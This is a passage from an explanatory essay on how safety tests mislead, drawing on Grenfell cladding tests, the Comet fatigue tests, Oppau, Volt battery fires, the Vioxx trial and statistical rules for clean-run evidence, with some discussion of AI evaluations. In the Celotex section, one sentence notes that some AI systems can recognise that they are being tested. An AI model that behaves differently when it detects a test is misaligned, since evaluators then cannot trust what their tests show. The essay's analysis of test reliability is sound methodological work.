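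Arconic, by contrast, had the cassette result and withheld it. In March 2010 Wehrle told colleagues to keep the cassettes' failure to meet Class B "VERY CONFIDENTIAL!!!!". The BBA asked for new information during its reviews of the certificate, but Arconic never mentioned the failed tests. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that the company had deliberately and dishonestly concealed them.

Wehrle, who worked at Arconic, said in its defence that the 2004 cassette result had puzzled everyone there and that they regarded it as a rogue result. He also argued that the result came from a single specimen and was not a valid classification, and that the BBA could have asked for anything else it needed. Arconic argued that the certificate stated only that the panels could reach Class B in some configurations, and that designers were responsible for checking that a product suited their building.

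The first of these is the most plausible, since a single odd result can be a mistake. But a company that believes a result is mistaken can repeat the test, and Arconic waited more than six years to do so. When the cassettes failed again in 2011, it still did not tell the BBA. Its contract required it to disclose all its test data, whether or not the data led to a classification. Designers could not allow for a result they had never seen, and they bought certified products largely to avoid investigating each one themselves.

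Wehrle refused to give oral evidence, citing a French law that restricts the disclosure of commercial information to foreign proceedings. The Inquiry therefore never heard his answer to the charge of dishonesty. It relied on his written statement, his emails and evidence from Schmidt, who accepted that the cassette results would probably have stayed secret if the fire had not happened.

### The BS 8414 wall test

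Burning a complete wall avoids the main weakness of a surface test. Under the British standard BS 8414, a laboratory builds the whole cladding system, including the insulation, the air gap, the fixings and the barriers meant to stop fire inside the gap, on a rig at least 8 m high. The main face is about 2.6 m wide, and a narrower wing meets it at a right angle. A large stack of timber burns for about half an hour in an opening 2 m square at the foot of the main face, to imitate a fire breaking out of a room through a window.

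Temperature sensors sit at two levels, 2.5 m and 5 m above the opening. BS 8414 describes how to run the test, but the pass criteria come from a separate BRE guide, BR 135. Timing starts when the temperature at a lower-level sensor outside the wall has risen by 200 °C and stayed at least that high for 30 seconds. The wall fails if, within the next 15 minutes, the temperature at any upper-level sensor, whether in front of the cladding or inside its layers, rises by more than 600 °C for at least 30 seconds. If flames go over the top of the rig, the laboratory ends the test early and the wall does not pass.

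These criteria are strict enough to fail a wall that carries fire upwards quickly. Wehrle wrote in 2011 that it would be very difficult for Reynobond cassettes to pass. But the result depends on temperatures at a few places during a quarter of an hour. A wall that spreads fire more slowly can pass, and so can one whose weak point is a detail absent from the rig, such as the surround of a real window. The standard describes the test arrangement openly, so a careful reader can allow for these limits.

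A pass also applies only to the wall that the laboratory tested. Kingspan, which made about 5% of the insulation on Grenfell Tower, hoped to apply one pass to many other walls. Its product, K15, was a combustible foam board, which English guidance allowed on tall buildings only as part of a wall that had passed a BS 8414 test. On 31 May 2005 BRE tested K15 behind 6 mm cement-based boards, and the wall appeared to meet the criteria. Builders never used boards of that kind as a rainscreen, but Kingspan had chosen them to represent any rainscreen that doesn't burn. The employee who arranged the test told his managers that day that success would remove any limitation on selling K15 for high-rise buildings.

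Rainscreens that don't burn can still behave very differently in a fire. Aluminium sheet melts at about 660 °C, which a fire on this rig can reach, and then stops protecting the foam. A cement board may stay in place much longer. How a rainscreen cracks, how its fixings hold and how much air can get behind it also matter, so a pass with one kind of board doesn't show how the others would behave.

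Kingspan's witnesses said that BRE had suggested the arrangement and led them to expect a report covering other non-combustible rainscreens, then changed its mind. Sarah Colwell, a fire specialist at BRE, denied this. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found her evidence unconvincing and thought it more likely than not that advice from BRE had encouraged Kingspan's belief. But Kingspan could no longer rely on that belief by January 2008 at the latest, because the same employee had by then told his managers that approval extended only to what BRE had tested.

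By then Kingspan had also changed the insulation boards, introducing a different blowing agent (the substance that makes the bubbles in the foam) and perforating the foil. Its witnesses disagreed over whether the old version left the market in 2006 or 2007. After that, the 2005 result was for a wall with an unrealistic outer layer and an insulation board that customers could no longer buy.

Celotex supplied most of the insulation on Grenfell Tower. One of its test rigs failed in February 2014, and a second passed at BRE that May. The second rig contained fire-resistant magnesium oxide boards in critical positions around the temperature sensors, and the test report did not mention them. The people who build a test wall know where the laboratory will measure, whereas some AI systems can recognise a test themselves.

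Leaving those boards out of the report is a separate problem from the limits of BS 8414 itself. Readers could compare the reported wall with their own building, but they had no way to know that the laboratory had tested a different wall. Celotex has blamed former employees, and has said that independent testers later burned the wall as reported, without the extra boards, and that it met the criteria. That result is relevant to how dangerous the reported wall is, but it doesn't make the 2014 test evidence about it, because nobody burned that wall in 2014. We can't learn much about Grenfell Tower from either test, because Celotex's rig had cement-based boards on the outside where the tower had polyethylene-cored panels.

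### The Comet cabin and its earlier loads

A test piece with the same shape and material as the product can still behave differently because of what has already happened to it. On 10 January 1954 a de Havilland Comet, the first type of jet airliner to carry passengers, broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. Another Comet was lost near Naples on 8 April. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Civil Aircraft Accident* (1955), the report of the official court of inquiry, traces the Elba accident to *metal fatigue*, in which a crack grows slowly through a part under repeated loads, each too small to break it alone. The court heard that the same explanation appeared to fit the Naples accident, although there was too little wreckage to be sure.

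The Comet flew at about twice the height of other airliners of its day, so the air inside its cabin pressed much harder against the skin. The working pressure difference, which the court called P, was 8.25 pounds per square inch. Each flight applied and removed this load once.

British rules required a cabin to withstand 1⅓P without permanent deformation and to be designed for 2P. De Havilland designed for 2½P and tested to 2P. It built a 26-foot front section of the cabin, with typical windows, hatches and a door, and loaded it about 30 times to pressures between P and 2P and about 2,000 times to slightly more than P. The company and the Air Registration Board, which oversaw airworthiness, believed that a cabin that survived 2P would not fail from fatigue in service.

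By mid-1953 engineers had begun to doubt that belief, so de Havilland tested for fatigue directly. It already had the old front section, so it applied P to that another 16,000 times. The section failed in September, when a fatigue crack spread from the corner of a window. The same kind of failure destroyed the Elba aircraft four months later. But the section had withstood about 18,000 pressurisations before failing, and de Havilland expected a Comet to make about 10,000 flights in its working life, so it concluded that the cabin had an ample margin.

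After the Naples accident, the Royal Aircraft Establishment (RAE), the government's aviation research centre, tested a Comet that had been in airline service. Its engineers put the cabin in a large tank, filled both with water, and pumped more water into the cabin to imitate each flight. They used water because a cabin pressurised with air would have released as much energy as a 500-pound bomb if it burst. They also flexed the wings to reproduce gusts, and about every 1,000 simulated flights they raised the pressure to 1⅓P. The cabin failed at the corner of a window.

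| Cabin | Pressurisations before failure |
|---|---|
| De Havilland's test section, 1953 | about 18,000 |
| Airliner in the RAE's water tank, 1954 | 3,060, of which 1,230 were real flights |
| Aircraft lost near Elba | 1,290 |
| Aircraft lost near Naples | 900 |

The test section had lasted almost six times as long as the cabin in the tank, 14 times as long as the Elba aircraft and 20 times as long as the one lost near Naples.

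Its earlier overloading helps to explain why. Stress concentrates at the corner of a window, as it does at a notch in a sheet of paper. From measurements on the cabin in the tank, the RAE estimated that the stress at the very edge of the skin was 43,000 pounds per square inch at normal pressure. At 2P it should therefore have reached 86,000, well above the stress of about 65,000 at which the alloy broke, yet de Havilland's section had survived that pressure. The company took this as a reason to distrust the RAE's estimate.

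The court's expert assessors resolved the paradox by pointing out that the metal is ductile. The most heavily stressed metal, at the edge, stretches permanently instead of breaking, and the metal around it takes more of the load. When the pressure comes off, the surrounding metal springs back and squeezes the stretched part, which is now slightly too big for its space.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the stress at the edge reaches 65,000 at 2P and can rise no further. Removing the pressure lowers the stress by 86,000, the figure simple proportion would give for 2P, and leaves it at 65,000 − 86,000 = −21,000, where the minus sign means compression. Applying normal pressure then adds 43,000 and brings the stress to 22,000, about half that in a cabin never loaded to 2P. Fatigue cracks grow mainly when the metal is in tension, so every later cycle does less damage.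 De Havilland's strength test had therefore made that piece of cabin a poor specimen for a fatigue test.

Some passenger aircraft had gone through a milder version of this treatment. The Elba aircraft had a proving test to 1⅓P in November 1953, after a door repair. By the same arithmetic, that load would have raised the stress at the edge of the skin to about 57,000, so any protective compression it left would have been much smaller.

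Overloading was probably not the only reason the test section lasted so long. The section was only part of a cabin, so de Havilland had closed its open end with a stiff bulkhead, close to the windows of most interest. The assessors thought the bulkhead could have appreciably changed the stresses around these windows, but could not say whether it made the structure stronger or weaker. The section differed from a real cabin in both its loading history and its mounting, and the test could not separate their effects.

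Chance may also have played a part, because cabins built to the same drawings do not all last equally long. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation report gives a range of at least nine to one between the strongest and the weakest when the stress is high. If de Havilland's section had been the strongest in a range of exactly nine to one, the weakest would still have lasted 2,000 flights, more than either lost aircraft completed. The true range may be wider, so chance could still explain the result. But the other three cabins fall within a range of 3.4 to one, so the test section looks like an outlier.

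Walter Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, was not entirely satisfied that fatigue had caused the Elba accident. He treated the roughly 3,000 flights of the cabin in the tank as a fair average and thought it improbable that two other cabins would both fail at about 1,000. This was a sensible objection to relying on the tank test alone, because one specimen is not enough to establish the average. But investigators also found signs of fatigue in the wreckage, at a window in the cabin roof close to where the first break had begun, and Tye could not name a cause that the RAE had failed to consider.

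The tank test was more realistic than de Havilland's, but it also strained the cabin less than real flights did, because it left out engine vibration, buffeting by the air and the loads of take-off and landing. Percy Walker, head of the RAE's structures department, estimated that 3,060 flights in the tank might correspond to about 2,500 in service. According to *Comet Inquiry* (1954), in the New Zealand newspaper the *Press*, a lawyer for the pilots' association asked him what safe life he would infer from a cabin that failed after 9,000 flying hours, the age of the one in the tank. Walker replied that he would not have thought it worth flying at all.

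The 1953 result affected the response to the Elba accident. The airline BOAC grounded its Comets, and a committee looked for causes. It considered fatigue in the wings but had no reason to suspect the main structure of the cabin, and de Havilland's designers still believed that the 18,000 loadings had removed any doubt about the cabin's fatigue life. The committee thought fire was the most likely cause and had many parts modified. Passenger flights resumed on 23 March 1954, 16 days before the Naples accident.

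The court did not blame de Havilland for relying on its tests to 2P, which followed what engineers then regarded as good practice, and nobody suggested that the company had wilfully ignored a danger. Unlike Arconic, which withheld from the BBA a result that contradicted its claim, de Havilland had a result that seemed to support its claim. It did not recognise what the earlier loads had done to the specimen.

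### Oppau and the new drying process

At BASF's fertilizer works in Oppau, near Ludwigshafen, stored fertilizer set as hard as rock, and workers routinely broke it up with small explosive charges. According to BASF's *100th anniversary of the Oppau explosion*, a series of tests had "seemingly proven" that this was safe, and workers had carried out more than 20,000 such blasts without problems. On the morning of 21 September 1921, a blast set off part of the fertilizer itself. The explosion killed more than 500 people, injured about 2,000 and broke windows more than 80 km away.

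The fertilizer was a mixture of two salts, one explosive and one inert. Hörcher (2016), in *Oppau 1921*, reviewed the evidence for BASF, drawing mainly on investigations from the 1920s. Before the disaster, chemists had tested mixtures of different proportions and found that the one made at Oppau did not explode. They therefore treated composition as the deciding factor, and the works analysed its product frequently to keep the proportions right. That reasoning was sound as long as nothing else about the fertilizer changed.

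At the beginning of 1921 the works switched entirely to a new drying process. The process altered the physical form of the fertilizer in several ways but not its average composition, so the routine analyses did not reveal the danger. After the explosion, a state laboratory in Berlin tested such changes and found that they made the salt easier to set off.

Hörcher describes a second effect of the new process, which also produced a fine dust containing more of the explosive salt than the rest of the product. The dust made up well under 1% of output, too little to show in an average sample. It floated through the silo and settled at the edge, where nobody cleared it away, and by September there may have been about 100 tonnes of it. Hörcher thinks it likely that workers blasted in or near this dust and that it exploded, setting off some of the ordinary fertilizer, which the new process had made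 less stable. The size of the crater suggests that 300 to 400 of the 4,500 tonnes in the silo exploded.

The explosion happened during the second blasting operation after the change, so nearly all of the 20,000 uneventful blasts involved a fertilizer the works no longer made. Those blasts were good evidence about the old fertilizer, but repeating them could never reveal a danger it did not have. The new fertilizer had been through only one uneventful operation. Anyone who divided accidents by blasts would have missed this, because the blasts looked alike and the product's average composition was unchanged.

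The timing is strong circumstantial evidence against the drying process, but Hörcher does not consider the case proven. The explosion destroyed the material most capable of exploding, so investigators could not examine it or work out how much each change had contributed. Some samples from a neighbouring silo contained more of the explosive salt than they should have, which supports the theory, but that silo had not exploded. The German parliament's committee had concluded that nobody could reliably determine the cause. It also accepted that the managers, chemists and supervising authorities had acted in good faith, given the tests and the long record of blasts.

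*A factual clarification and chemical-technical reassessment of the 1921 Oppau explosion disaster*, published by the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI) in 2016, the same year as Hörcher's account, also blames the new drying process. It describes the process's effect on the fertilizer as "an unforeseen disaster in waiting". FFI puts more emphasis on the physical characteristics that the process gave the fertilizer, whereas Hörcher's sequence begins with dust of the wrong composition, and the physical changes are needed to explain why the explosion spread.

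Whether better sampling could have revealed the danger depends on which explanation is right. If the dust was essential, chemists could have found the danger by sampling the edges of the silo instead of relying on averages. If the physical changes alone were enough, even a silo with uniform contents would have been dangerous, and no chemical analysis would have shown it.

Hörcher concludes that a company should find out how a process change will affect a material's hazardous properties before making the change. To do this, BASF's chemists would have had to recognise drying as a change that could affect those properties, and FFI judges that the science of the time was inadequate for understanding what happened. But they could have repeated their explosion tests on the new fertilizer without a complete theory. Those tests might also have missed the danger, but they would at least have used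 the material that was in the silo.

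## Tests that end before the failure

A test can use the right product, at full size and mounted as in service, and still miss a failure that comes too late to count. The test may be shorter than the delay before the failure, or people may go on observing after a cut-off date but stop counting the failures they see. In a series of tests, a tester may also repeat a failed test until it passes and report only the pass, or report every result but end the series as soon as the results look good enough.

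### Delays longer than the test

Suppose a damaged battery of a faulty design catches fire after 72 hours on average, and its chance of catching fire in the next hour stays the same however long it has survived (an exponential delay). The probability of a fire within t hours is then 1 − exp(−t/72), so a 24-hour test catches 28% of these failures. Testing more batteries makes up for the short test. Ten independent runs reveal the fault 96% of the time, because the chance that all ten batteries survive 24 hours is about 4%.

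Many failures happen only after something else does, such as heat reaching a vulnerable part or liquid leaking onto a circuit. If no fire can start in the first 30 hours, a 24-hour test will never catch one, however many times the laboratory repeats it. Both kinds of delay in the following table average 72 hours, but the second consists of a fixed 30-hour wait followed by an exponential delay averaging 42 hours.

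| Testing | Chance of a fire if one can start at any time | Chance of a fire if none can start before 30 hours |
|---|---|---|
| One 24-hour run | 28% | 0% |
| Ten 24-hour runs | 96% | 0% |
| One 240-hour run | 96% | 99% |

The last two rows use the same 240 hours of testing. How the laboratory divides those hours makes no difference with the first kind of delay, but splitting them into day-long runs makes the test worthless with the second. A tester who doesn't know which kind to expect should therefore make at least some of the runs long.

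Heat conduction causes a delay of the second kind, and the delay grows steeply with size. As with the charcoal piles, a block s times as wide in every direction has 1/s as much surface per kilogram. Heat also has s times as far to travel, so the block takes s² times as long to warm through. If the centre of a 10 cm cube needs two hours to reach the oven's temperature, the centre of a 3 m cube of the same material, which is 30 times as wide, needs 900 times as long, or 75 days.

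Few laboratories could wait that long, which is a second reason for testing small samples at high temperatures, as UN Test N.4 does. In Frank-Kamenetskii's theory, two piles with the same δ go through the same stages, but the time each stage takes is proportional to the square of the pile's width. One day in the oven for a 10 cm cube therefore corresponds to about 900 days for a 3 m cube, so N.4's 24 hours are long enough.

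### How long to watch a damaged battery

Lithium-ion batteries can catch fire weeks after an impact. On 12 May 2011 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, ran a side-impact test on a Chevrolet Volt, a plug-in hybrid car, followed by a rollover test. According to NHTSA, the battery heated up and caused a fire 21 days later.

That November the agency tried to reproduce the fire by striking and rotating three battery packs. The trade magazine Automotive Fleet gave the dates. The pack tested on 16 November did not catch fire. The one tested on 18 November began to smoke and throw sparks shortly after engineers turned it upside down, within hours of the impact. The pack tested on 17 November warmed only temporarily at first, but it caught fire a week later.

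General Motors then modified the car to keep its structure from pushing into the battery. Torque News, a motoring website, reported that a modified Volt went through another side impact on 22 December and did not catch fire in three weeks of observation. The first fire had also taken three weeks to start, so the test would have missed a slightly slower failure. The better evidence for the modification was that nothing had penetrated the battery and no coolant had leaked. Scientific American reported in *Could Chevy Volt Lithium-Ion Battery Fires Burn Out Interest in EVs* that the May crash had damaged the battery and ruptured a coolant line. Engineers could check for both without waiting for a fire.

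Standard battery tests allow much less time. China's mandatory standard for electric-car batteries, GB 38031, has two editions, from 2020 and 2025. In its drafting notes for the 2025 edition, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (2024) compared the 2020 text with international rules.

| Test | Observation afterwards |
|---|---|
| Single cell heated to 130 °C for 30 minutes (GB 38031) | 1 hour |
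| Whole battery short-circuited, overheated or overcharged to check its protection (GB 38031) | 1 hour |
| Battery pack cycled between hot and cold (GB 38031) | 2 hours |
| The same kind of test under the international standard ISO 6469-1 | 1 hour |
| Battery pack exposed to burning petrol (GB 38031) | 2 hours, or until its surface cools below 45 °C |

A two-hour watch would have missed the Volt fires that came after 7 and 21 days.

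The biggest change in the 2025 edition concerns thermal propagation, the spread of thermal runaway from one cell to the rest of the battery. A laboratory forces one cell into runaway and watches what the others do. The 2020 edition required a warning five minutes before the occupants were in danger. International rules are still similar. According to Japan's transport ministry (2025), which summarised the UN rule as amended that March, a car passes if the cell does not run away, or if the car warns the driver and then goes five minutes without fire, explosion or smoke in the cabin. These rules are meant to give people time to get out, and five minutes may be enough. But a pass is no evidence of what the car will do if left in a garage overnight.

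China's drafters wanted to protect property as well as passengers, and parked cars as well as moving ones. The new edition of *Electric vehicles traction battery safety requirements* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025) therefore forbids any fire or explosion in the propagation test. It also requires a warning within five minutes of the first cell going into thermal runaway. These rules have applied to new models since 1 July 2026 and will apply to existing models from 1 July 2027.

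A ban on fire has no natural time limit, so the drafters had to decide when a laboratory could stop watching. They wanted a period long enough that a later fire would be very unlikely, but not so long that testing became too slow. They chose at least two hours because other pack-level tests in the standard used that period. They also required every monitored point to be no hotter than 60 °C, a condition taken from an ISO amendment. The final rule keeps both requirements, according to *Acting upon regulation GB38031-2025* (2025), a white paper by AVL, an engineering company that helps carmakers comply. The white paper describes the rule as forbidding flames "indefinitely", but a laboratory can confirm only that no flames appeared while it was watching.

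The temperature condition is the more useful part of this stopping rule because it makes the laboratory keep watching a battery that is still hot. It might miss a battery like the Volt pack that warmed up, cooled down and burned a week later. But that pack had crash damage, and a pack in which one cell has gone into thermal runaway may fail differently. The Volt fires show that two hours can be too short after a crash, but they don't establish how long a propagation test should last.

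The attempt to start the runaway can also end too soon. The standard recommends driving a nail into the cell, heating it from outside, or heating it with a small built-in element. If none of these methods makes the cell run away, the battery passes. In the drafters' trials on lithium iron phosphate cells, a 450-watt internal heater caused runaway in 0.4 minutes, but a 180-watt heater took 26.8 minutes. A laboratory that switched off the weaker heater after 20 minutes would have concluded that it could not trigger runaway. Under the draft, the internal heater was to stay on until runaway occurred.

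Liu Guibin, a senior official at the body that drafts China's vehicle standards, expects the new edition to prevent many fires. But he told China Automotive News (2025) that a battery that passes could still burn in use. Manufacturers choose the samples they send to the laboratory, and he said production quality and drivers' habits also affect the risk.

### Three heart attacks after the cut-off

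Clinical trials usually set a date after which new events no longer count. The VIGOR trial compared Merck's painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) with an older drug, naproxen, in people with rheumatoid arthritis, mainly to find out whether rofecoxib caused fewer stomach problems. The researchers also recorded heart attacks, but stopped counting them about a month before they stopped counting stomach events. In that month, three more patients had heart attacks, all on rofecoxib.

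The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the trial in November 2000 without those three cases. Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005), the journal's editors, recalculated the risk in *Expression of Concern*.

| Heart attacks counted | Rofecoxib | Naproxen | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the cut-off | 17 | 4 | 4.25 | 1.39 to 17.37 |
| Including the three later cases | 20 | 4 | 5.00 | 1.68 to 20.13 |

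The three cases mattered more for a subgroup. The published article had concluded that the risk of heart attack differed between patients who already had a medical reason to take aspirin and those who did not. All three late heart attacks were in patients without such a reason. Adding them raised the count in that group from 9 to 12, against 4 on naproxen, and the risk ratio from 2.25 to 3.00. Curfman and colleagues called the article's conclusion about the two groups misleading. (Even the higher ratio has a confidence interval of 0.91 to 12.78, so these patients alone could not establish the danger.)

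The editors had learned of the three cases in 2001, when the US Food and Drug Administration released updated data, and assumed that the authors had heard about them too late. In November 2005 they saw a memorandum, disclosed in a lawsuit over the drug, which showed that at least two of the authors had known of the cases by 5 July 2000. That was at least two weeks before they submitted the first revision and four and a half months before publication. The editors also found that someone had deleted other data on heart problems from the manuscript two days before its first submission.

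The authors replied that they had fixed the cut-off in advance and that the extra cases would not have changed the trial's conclusions about the heart. PharmaTimes reported their reply in *Merck defends VIGOR trial publication*, along with Merck's statement that it had promptly told the regulator about the later cases. The article gave the cut-off as 20 February 2000, but the journal's recalculation uses 10 February.

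The authors had a point about the size of the effect, since the ratio was above four without the missing cases. A date fixed in advance also stops researchers from choosing a convenient one later. But the trial had less time to detect harm to the heart than benefit to the stomach. An earlier cut-off doesn't change the risk ratio on average, but it leaves fewer events to count, which makes the trial less sensitive to harm. The heart attack rate on rofecoxib, calculated from the journal's figures, was 7.3 per 1,000 patient-years before the cut-off and 7.8 after it, so the late cases were not an unusual cluster. Once the authors knew about these cases, they could have reported them separately without moving the date.

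The article attributed the difference to naproxen lowering risk, which probably obscured the danger more than the missing cases did. Even a complete count might have reassured a reader who accepted that explanation.

A later trial, APPROVe, compared rofecoxib with a placebo, so nobody could attribute a difference to naproxen. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial* (Bresalier, Sandler, Quan and colleagues, 2005) reported the heart and circulation results. The patients had a history of polyps in the large bowel, and the researchers planned three years of treatment to see whether the drug prevented new ones. Their main analysis counted events during treatment and for 14 days after a patient's last dose.

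Counting only events within 14 days of the last dose makes sense if the drug's effect ends soon after treatment, because later heart attacks then mostly have other causes, and including them makes the two groups look more alike. But if the harm outlasts the treatment, the limit leaves some of it out. A patient who stopped taking the drug because of chest pain and had a heart attack on day 15 would not count. The rofecoxib trial still found about twice the risk of heart attack and stroke, and Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004. However, an analysis that stops at 14 days can't show how long the danger lasts after a patient stops taking the drug.

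### Repeating a test or stopping at a good moment

A product that fails 80% of its tests has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.8⁵) and an 89% chance in ten. Suppose half the products sent to a laboratory are this bad and the rest always pass. A product that passes its only test then has a 17% chance of being bad. If the manufacturer could test it up to five times and reports only that it passed, the chance is 40%.

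Retesting can be legitimate, as it was for the Volt, because General Motors had changed the car and the earlier fires were evidence about a different design. The Deepwater Horizon crew, however, changed only where they took the reading. A reader can tell these cases apart only if the report describes every attempt and what changed between them.

Full reporting is not enough if the tester also chooses when to stop. Suppose the standard allows at most one failure in ten runs, and a bad product fails one run in five. A tester who commits to 30 runs and allows up to three failures will pass the bad product 12% of the time. A second tester checks the results against the same standard after every run from the tenth onwards, stops and passes the product as soon as it meets the standard, and rejects it only if it hasn't met the standard by the 30th run. This tester will pass the bad product 42% of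 the time.

The second tester has hidden nothing, but the bad product gets three chances to pass, after runs 10, 20 and 30, because the standard allows one more failure at each of those points. Most of the mistaken passes come at run 10, when a bad product has a 38% chance of having failed no more than once. The tester would reject the product only at the end, so every test that stops early ends in a pass.

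### Wald's sequential test

Stopping early is safe if the tester chooses the rule in advance and makes it strict enough to allow for repeated looks at the results. The statistician Abraham Wald developed such a rule, the *sequential probability ratio test*, in the 1940s. The tester first picks two failure rates to tell apart, say 20% for a bad product and 5% for a good one. The likelihood ratio for a bad product against a good one starts at 1, and the tester updates it after each run. A clean run multiplies it by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.842, and a failure multiplies it by 0.20/0.05, or 4.

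Let α be the acceptable chance of rejecting a good product and β the acceptable chance of passing a bad one. Wald's boundaries are:

- pass the product when the ratio falls to β/(1 − α) or below
- reject it when the ratio rises to (1 − β)/α or above

Testing continues while the likelihood ratio is between the two boundaries. With α at 10% and β at 5%, the tester passes the product if the ratio falls to 0.056 and rejects it if the ratio rises to 9.5. Suppose the first six runs are clean, the seventh fails and every later run is clean.

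| Runs so far | Failures | Likelihood ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.36 | continue |
| 7 | 1 | 1.43 | continue |
| 17 | 1 | 0.26 | continue |
| 25 | 1 | 0.065 | continue |
| 26 | 1 | 0.054 | pass |

Without the failure, the product would have passed after 17 runs. Two failures in the first five runs would have led to rejection.

The rule controls errors however often the tester looks at the results. Every sequence of results that ends in a pass has a likelihood ratio of at most 0.056, so it is at most 0.056 times as probable for a bad product as for a good one. Adding up all such sequences shows that a bad product's total chance of passing is also at most 0.056 times a good product's, and therefore at most 5.6%. (The small excess over β arises because Wald's boundaries are approximations.)

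The rule usually saves runs as well. A fixed plan with these error rates needs 44 runs and allows up to four failures. Wald's formula gives an average of about 25 runs for a good product, and a bad one usually needs fewer. *AgentAssay* (2026) applies the method to AI agents, whose results vary from run to run. In its example of distinguishing a 90% pass rate from an 80% one, a fixed plan needs about 109 trials, while a sequential test averages about 52 if the agent's true rate is 90%. *AgentAssay* also cites the theorem that no test with the same error limits needs fewer trials on average when the true rate equals either of the two specified rates.

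A series can take many more runs than the average, though, because a product with a failure rate between the two specified ones can keep the ratio between the boundaries for a long time. Testers with a limited budget may therefore have to set a maximum number of runs, and they must decide in advance what to conclude if they reach it. Calling every unfinished series a pass would increase the chance of passing a bad product.

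The same method can support a claim that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, listed for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi ask when k successes in n independent trials justify concluding that a model's true success rate is below a safety threshold p₀. According to their abstract, a sequential test gives the same guarantees as a fixed one with up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is truly absent. They also report that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings, which the abstract doesn't name, had too little statistical power for the thresholds their policy claims implied.

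Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also correct for testing many capabilities at once, since each extra test adds to the chance of a false all-clear. The Bonferroni correction, one of the two they use, divides the permitted error by the number of tests. If an evaluator checks ten capabilities and wants at most a 5% chance of wrongly clearing any of them, each test may have only a 0.5% chance. With the failure rates in the example above, the stricter limit raises the number of consecutive clean runs needed for a pass from 17 to 31.

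Wald's test counts failures that the tester has already defined. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) covers a different case, in which a developer examines an AI system's outputs one by one and worries about kinds of failure that have not yet appeared. After each output, its method gives an upper limit on the probability that the next one will contain a failure substantively different from all those seen so far. With high probability, these limits hold no matter when the developer stops, even if they decide to stop because of the results. A developer could therefore set a target in advance and end the test as soon as the limit falls below it.

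None of these methods can correct for individual runs that are too short. If a battery takes 30 hours to catch fire and each run lasts 24, no run will produce a fire, and the battery will pass Wald's test after the seventeenth run.

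## How many clean runs are needed

In the example of Wald's test, 17 clean runs were enough to pass a product because a bad product failed one run in five. Many dangers are much rarer, and rarer failures take more clean runs to rule out.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on each run with probability p, and no run affects any other. The chance that n runs are all clean is then (1 − p)^n. A tester who has seen n clean runs can ask how high p could be before such a series would count as remarkable luck. The usual convention sets the limit at luck of one in twenty, so p solves

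(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is an upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate, and statisticians call it the *rule of three*.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, trace the rule to papers from 1981 and 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded fellow surgeons of it when some were claiming no deaths, or even no complications, from keyhole operations. After 30 operations without a complication, the true complication rate could still be nearly 10%. The approximation is good above about 30 runs, but for ten runs it gives a limit of 30%, while the exact limit is 26%.

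AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests for testing AI models, has 520 prompts. A model that refuses all of them could still comply with 0.57% of such requests. At that rate, a million similar requests would produce about 5,700 harmful answers.

The limit is deliberately pessimistic, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against mixing it with ordinary estimates. Suppose one surgeon has had no complications in 30 operations and another has had one in 30. Using the rule of three for the first and the observed proportion for the second gives 10% and 3.3%, which makes the surgeon with no complications look worse.

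The following table gives the chance that a system with a known failure rate produces a clean sheet.

| True failure rate | 250 runs | 520 runs | 2,100 runs | 10,000 runs | 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
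| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A system with a 1% failure rate would almost certainly fail at least once in 520 runs. With a failure rate of one in 10,000, all 520 runs would be clean 95% of the time. A perfectly safe system would always produce 520 clean runs, so a clean result barely helps to distinguish it from a system that fails once in 10,000 runs.

### Software for aircraft and reactors

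Engineers who wrote safety-critical software faced this problem decades before AI evaluators did. Their most quoted requirement, for civil airliners, was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that this is reasonable, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But by the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 300,000 years.

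Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by a Bayesian route. If an observer has no prior opinion about the failure rate and sees a program run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 clean hours, the program has an even chance of running cleanly for another 1,000. Even odds of a billion clean hours would require observing a billion first. Strong prior beliefs could shorten the test, but someone who wants even odds of a million hours after testing for only 1,000 must practically believe before the test that the program will run for a million.

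*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) uses a stricter requirement, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. One copy of a system that just met this requirement would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for a failure to 114 years, but few projects can afford to test more than ten.

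Developers who fix each bug as they find it can try to extrapolate from the improvement so far. Butler and Finelli did this for a program whose failure probability was 98% per input after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. Testing tends to find the frequent faults first, leaving the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

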